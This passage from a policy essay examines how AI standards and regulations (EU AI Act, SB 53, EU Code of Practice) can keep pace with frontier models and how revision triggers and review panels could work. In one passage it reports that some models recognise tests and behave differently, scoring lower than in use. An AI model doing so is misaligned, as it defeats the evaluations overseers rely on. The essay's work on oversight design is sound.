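ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) describes how an organisation should manage its AI work, and ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) gives guidance on AI risk. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that these standards mainly address narrow AI, and that committees largely developed them before general-purpose models emerged. A committee that waited for the ordinary review would take up the problem in about 2028, two years after the paper described it.

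The AI Act's dates come from the European Commission's *Article 112*. The Act's yearly check may already have had some effect. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and the amendment referred to the yearly check. The ban took effect in December 2026, 28 months after the Act came into force. Public alarm about "nudification" apps might have led to the ban anyway.

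Article 112 also requires the EU's AI Office to develop a method for evaluating risk levels when it considers additions to the lists. The AI Act sets dates but has no test comparable to the FAA's for novel features.

### A threshold that can go wrong in two directions

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model counts as one of the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer then has extra duties concerning large-scale risks. The Commission must adjust the threshold when technical progress requires it. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A change could therefore take effect within six months of the Commission's decision, far faster than any standards committee acted in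 the earlier cases.

In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice asked for action on the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 developers, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, most well behind the frontier. A year later, the threshold had not changed.

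The threshold can also miss progress. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) attributes most of that year's improvement in reasoning to better training methods rather than larger training runs. A developer could make a model much more capable this way without using much more computing power. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, but someone must first notice the model.

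California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Starting in 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the act's definitions, but changing them requires a new law. Large developers must review their safety frameworks every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

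New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers covered by the New York law will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) says the Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Incident reports and audits mainly help regulators enforce the rules, but they could also reveal a rule that no longer suits the technology.

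### The late European standards

European legislators expected technical standards to supply much of the detail behind the AI Act. As with machinery, anyone who follows a listed standard is presumed to comply.

The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) describes delays in writing standards for high-risk AI, such as AI that controls a safety function in a product. The Commission asked CEN and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC, for the standards in May 2023. The two bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, 41 months after the request, and the rest were still in development.

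The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. It pointed developers to the Code of Practice instead, but following the Code does not give them the same legal presumption as following a standard would.

The EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on 8 July 2026, less than four weeks before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The law postponed the rules for uses on the high-risk list by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council cited late standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons.

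According to Klarvo, a compliance vendor, the Commission had proposed tying the start of the rules to the availability of standards, but committees in the Parliament insisted on fixed dates. Fixed dates mean the rules may again take effect before the standards are ready, while waiting for the standards would let companies with people on the drafting committees delay the law by working slowly.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the postponement only provided more time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. If so, finishing the standards on time would not solve the main problem.

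In October 2026 the Commission proposed a broader reform. It would set clearer deadlines, let other standards organisations help with urgent or specialised work, and allow companies to rely on interim documents while a full standard is being prepared. The Commission could also use its own specifications as a fallback. It estimates these measures would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Parliament and the Council have yet to consider the proposal.

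Four years is still a long time for frontier AI. At that pace, a standard for general-purpose models that the European Commission requested in January 2027 would arrive in January 2031. By then the Commission would have been able to fine developers of these models for more than four years.

### The arithmetic of pace

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. The table compares these 13 months with the time that standards take.

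| Process | Length | Number of 13-month periods |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C, from decision to publication | 7 years | 6.5 |
| Average European standard now | 6 years | 5.5 |
| Average under the Commission's proposal | 4 years | 3.7 |
| Longest gap between reviews of the EU Code | 2 years | 1.8 |
| UL 4600, first to second edition | Almost 2 years | 1.8 |
| UL 4600, second to third edition | 1 year | 0.9 |

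Drafting time is only part of the delay, because people go on using a standard until its replacement appears. If a committee settles on its evidence when it starts writing, the evidence reaches its greatest age just before the next edition comes out:

greatest age = drafting time + time until the next edition

If a European standard takes six years to write and stays in use for five, the evidence behind it can be 11 years old by the end. Cutting the drafting time by a third, to four years, reduces that age by less than a fifth, to nine years. UL wrote the third edition of UL 4600 in 11 months but had not replaced it by mid-2026, when some of its evidence was more than four years old. A company that spends two months rewriting its framework every year never relies on evidence more than 14 months old. These figures are upper limits because committees can add new evidence while they draft.

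Even yearly updates may be too slow for frontier AI. The International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025 with the backing of 30 countries. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, who work on the report, published an interim update later that year because an annual report could not keep up with developments in AI. The report only describes the evidence, whereas a standard also has to pass votes on what companies must do.

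### Why hazards don't change at benchmark speed

A benchmark score can rise quickly because of a fairly ordinary improvement. Suppose that a freelance project has ten steps, all of which must go right, and that success on each step is independent. An agent that gets each step right 69 per cent of the time completes about 2.5 per cent of projects. At 91.5 per cent per step, it completes about 41 per cent:

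0.69¹⁰ ≈ 0.025 and 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.41

The same improvement raises the project score 16-fold but reduces the error rate per step by a factor of less than four. The project score is a better measure of the agent's commercial value, but the error rate may better reflect how much the underlying model has changed.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the test. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, had risen from about 5 to 25 per cent since the start of the year, while the best score on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, had risen only from about 75 to 85 per cent. Scores can also differ greatly between models at the same time. In Anthropic's November 2026 results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each scored about 21 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, half Fable's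 score.

None of these tests measures harm, which also depends on who can use a model, what systems it can reach, what safeguards surround it and whether anyone wants to misuse it. Good filters can keep the danger low while test scores rise, and a company can quickly increase the danger without changing the model by giving it internet access. The models involved in the Hugging Face intrusion caused harm without having to reach OpenAI's highest capability threshold.

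Some parts of a standard become outdated faster than others. A duty to report incidents makes sense however capable the model is, but a set of test questions may be useless within a year. Asking which parts depend on what models can do now is therefore more helpful than asking how often to revise the whole text.

### Calendars and triggers

A standard might require developers to test each new model on 200 hacking tasks before release, with stronger safeguards for models that solve more of them. Once the best models solve nearly all the tasks, the test can no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a far more dangerous one.

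On a fixed calendar, a committee might review this test every two years and take six months to replace it. If the test is equally likely to become outdated at any point between reviews, it will stay outdated for 18 months on average before it is replaced, and for 30 months at worst.

A fixed review schedule is useful because reviews happen even when nobody has complained. Anthropic's first yearly review, for example, found weaknesses that had caused no visible problems. Developers can also plan for a known date. But reviewers may reapprove the existing standard out of habit, and a two-year interval between reviews that would suit aircraft is long for AI models.

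A capability trigger starts the review when models reach a chosen score. The committee has to choose a score low enough to leave time for the work. Suppose the hacking test stops being useful when a model solves 90 per cent of the tasks, and scores rise as they did on the Remote Labor Index. There, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) grew by about 29 per cent a month. A score of 90 per cent means odds of 9, so six months earlier the odds would be:

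9 / 1.29⁶ ≈ 1.95

Odds of 1.95 correspond to a score of about 66 per cent, so the committee should start work when a model solves 132 of the 200 tasks, not when one solves 180.

The FAA wrote special conditions for the Boeing 787 well before the first delivery because its battery was novel, which supports using a trigger of this general kind. But a good trigger should operate more than once, and nothing obliged the agency to reconsider the approved tests when a cell vented in 2009.

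Triggers for a safety review work best when engineers agree on how to measure the condition that sets them off. Engineers can measure the temperature at which a battery cell begins to heat itself, but they have no agreed way to measure how much a model would help an attacker. OpenAI underestimated one of its models, and Bengio and colleagues report that some models can recognise tests and behave differently during them. If a model scores lower in tests than it would in use, the review starts late or not at all.

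Incident triggers avoid that problem, but they usually take effect only after something has gone wrong. The EU Code widens them to include near misses and incidents involving similar models, so the intrusion at Hugging Face could give OpenAI's competitors a reason to reassess their own frameworks too.

The Code also combines triggers with a yearly review. A company that signs it must reassess its framework when it has reasonable grounds to think the framework is or will become inadequate, and at least every 12 months after it puts a model on the market. Each reassessment must consider how the company expects to develop and use models over the following year. A trigger can prompt a reassessment before the yearly one is due, and the yearly review can catch problems that no trigger was designed for. The company still decides whether it has reasonable grounds, so the rule gives careful companies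 a useful routine but does less to check careless ones.

### A stable core with fast supplements

The committee could put the requirement to test for hacking ability in a core standard and the 200 tasks in a supplement. It would then replace the supplement whenever the tasks were no longer useful, and revise the core only if, say, two supplements in a row had to override the same core clause.

DO-178C is the best precedent because its supplements did not affect developers who did not need them. The same approach would suit frontier AI, where duties to report incidents and explain safety decisions will probably remain useful longer than any particular test.

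Adding supplements to a core standard fails when the core contains the mistaken assumption. A supplement for driverless cars would have had to contradict much of ISO 26262. Even with a better hacking test, OpenAI's rules for development would not have covered the models involved in the Hugging Face incident if those models were truly below its highest threshold.

General-purpose models create a further difficulty. An aircraft developer chooses the supplements that match the methods in use, and most projects need only a few. A frontier model can write software, answer questions about biology and operate a computer, so nearly every supplement would apply to it. With eight supplements there are 28 pairs that could conflict:

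8 × 7 / 2 = 28

Some dangers may also arise only from a combination of abilities. A model that can both plan experiments and operate laboratory equipment could pose a risk that separate supplements on each ability would not cover. Somebody would have to maintain the connections between supplements as well as the supplements themselves.

### Provisional text with an expiry date

In this version, the hacking test lapses after 18 months unless the committee votes to renew it. If a replacement takes six months to write, work has to begin by month 12. A test usually stays in force if nobody acts, but the deadline means that people who want to keep this one have to show that it still works.

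ISO used a provisional text for driver assistance and replaced it with a full standard after less than three and a half years, well before the provisional text would have expired. Carmakers could work from the provisional text in the meantime.

The weakness of an expiry date is that a replacement test may not be ready by then. When the AI Act's deadline approached without standards in place, legislators postponed it. A standards committee could likewise renew an outdated test because nobody had finished a better one, much as the FAA kept issuing special conditions for lithium batteries. If the test lapses instead, developers who dislike it can get rid of it by delaying its replacement.

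Carmakers had ISO 26262 to fall back on if the provisional text lapsed. Frontier AI has no equivalent, so an expiry rule would need a fallback that developers don't prefer to the expiring standard. For example, once the hacking test lapsed, the rule could require each developer to persuade the regulator separately that its model was safe to release. Developers would then want a new test as much as anyone.

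### Continuous revision

Under continuous maintenance rules like UL's, a tester who found that models were solving nearly all of a standard's hacking tasks could propose a new set immediately. Once the proposal was finished, the committee could approve it in about six weeks, allowing for a 14-day ballot and four weeks of public comment.

The history of UL 4600 shows that an open procedure can produce changes quickly but does not guarantee a steady supply of them. Changes can also come too often. If a developer needs three months to adapt its testing and the committee changes the tests every six weeks, two more sets will come out before the developer has adapted to the first. UL's transition periods reduce this burden but delay the benefit of each change.

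Continuous revision depends heavily on people who understand the technology and have time to write proposals. UL's panel drew on many kinds of organisation, but many of the people who know how the newest frontier models behave are employed by the few companies that build them, and they see the models months before anyone else. A committee can limit each company's votes, but that doesn't help outsiders write a good proposal about a model they haven't tested.

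No single revision rule suits every part of a standard. The core can be reviewed infrequently on a fixed schedule, since it should change only when something basic has gone wrong. Test sets need early expiry dates and triggers that prompt revision early. Continuous revision suits small, undisputed corrections, but it works poorly for settling disputes over how much risk is acceptable, because each side can keep proposing changes.

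### Standards now, or more agreement first

The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the EU Code's safety chapter favoured acting on what experts already knew. After nine months and several rounds of comments, they acknowledged difficult trade-offs but considered the chapter the best framework of its kind and a possible starting point for global standards. To deal with uncertainty, they chose to require methods that are at least state of the art and to update the text regularly, for example every two years.

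The slow pace of European standard-setting strengthens the case for starting early. If committees wait two years for more agreement and then take four years to write a standard, the first one will arrive around the end of 2032. Until then, each company will decide for itself what counts as adequate evidence. An early standard would at least let outsiders compare companies on the same terms.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues find a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" on frontier AI and warn that some emerging safety practices don't match established risk management and may even undermine it. A standard based on weak agreement could do harm, because following it can bring legal protection. Approval of Boeing's nail test, for example, made it harder to see how little the test had shown. Companies that built their procedures around an early test also have a reason to defend it.

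Ziosi and colleagues sort unsolved problems by what is missing, rather than proposing simply to wait. This helps a committee decide what it could write now. The examples in the table come from the earlier cases.

| What is missing | Example | What a committee could do |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific or technical agreement | How to tell whether test results reflect a model's full ability | Publish provisional methods with an expiry date |
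| A fit with established risk management | Companies set thresholds by capability, while safety standards consider the probability and severity of harm | Work out how the two approaches relate before fixing either |
| Good practice, despite agreement on what it is | Some of Anthropic's early tests omitted basic ways of drawing out a model's ability | Write a requirement now |

A committee can't use the number of unsolved problems in an area to judge whether the area is ready for a standard. The paper warns that a short list of problems may mean researchers don't yet understand the area well enough to say what is wrong.

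The two sides disagree less about duties that don't depend on a precise measurement. A developer can record changes to its framework, report incidents and state its assumptions even if no one agrees on how to test a model's hacking ability. Numerical limits are harder to justify at present. The AI Act's computing threshold is easy to measure, but two of its problems were clear within a year of the Act entering into force.

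A developer can also help by saying in advance what would change its mind. Under the EU Code, each company must tell the AI Office why it considers a model's risks acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail. If reviewers of the 787 had been told that its nail test assumed a cool battery in an unearthed case, they could have checked those assumptions against the aircraft.

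### Who should declare a standard outgrown

The power to declare a standard outgrown could go to AI companies, a standards committee, a regulator or an independent panel. The companies have the best information, but they also benefit when a burdensome rule is dropped.

Standards committees include more interests, but a minority can delay a revision. Regulators can act faster, but they may lack staff. The chairs of the EU Code reported that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for following developments at the frontier and considering what they meant for the Office's work. They asked for a special unit to do this and supported expanding the Office's AI safety team to 100 people.

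It would help to separate the power to declare a rule outgrown from the power to write its replacement. For the 787, the FAA did both, declaring its existing rules outgrown and writing new conditions, but then accepted weak evidence that Boeing had met those conditions. In California, the Department of Technology will recommend changes to the law's definitions, and the legislature will decide whether to adopt them. In the EU, a scientific panel can alert the Commission to a particular model, but these alerts don't cover whether the rules are adequate.

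An independent panel could have a similar power over standards. If the panel found, for example, that two separate testers could no longer tell the best models apart using the hacking test, it could require the committee to publish a replacement within six months. The regulator could impose a temporary test if the committee missed the deadline.

The panel would sometimes wrongly declare a standard outgrown. In the earlier hypothetical example, about three in four standards that showed a warning sign were still sound. A declaration should therefore start a review and leave the existing rule in force until the review ends. Otherwise a company could escape a rule by persuading the panel to question it. If the panel finds an immediate danger, the regulator could add a temporary safeguard, as the FAA does with special conditions.

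Keeping the old rule in force could also block progress, for instance by stopping a developer from using a better test than the official one. In aviation, applicants can avoid this problem by proposing an alternative to the acceptable means of compliance. The EU Code likewise recognises alternatives that are at least as safe and more efficient. A developer should have to show someone outside the company that its alternative meets those conditions.

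A panel can do this work only if it sees test results, near misses and earlier versions of the companies' frameworks. The EU Code requires companies to give the AI Office unredacted copies of each framework and explain every change, but a panel would need similar access of its own. It should also publish its predictions and review them later. If it declared a test outgrown in January and predicted that most leading models would solve 90 per cent of the tasks by July, anyone could then check whether it had been right.
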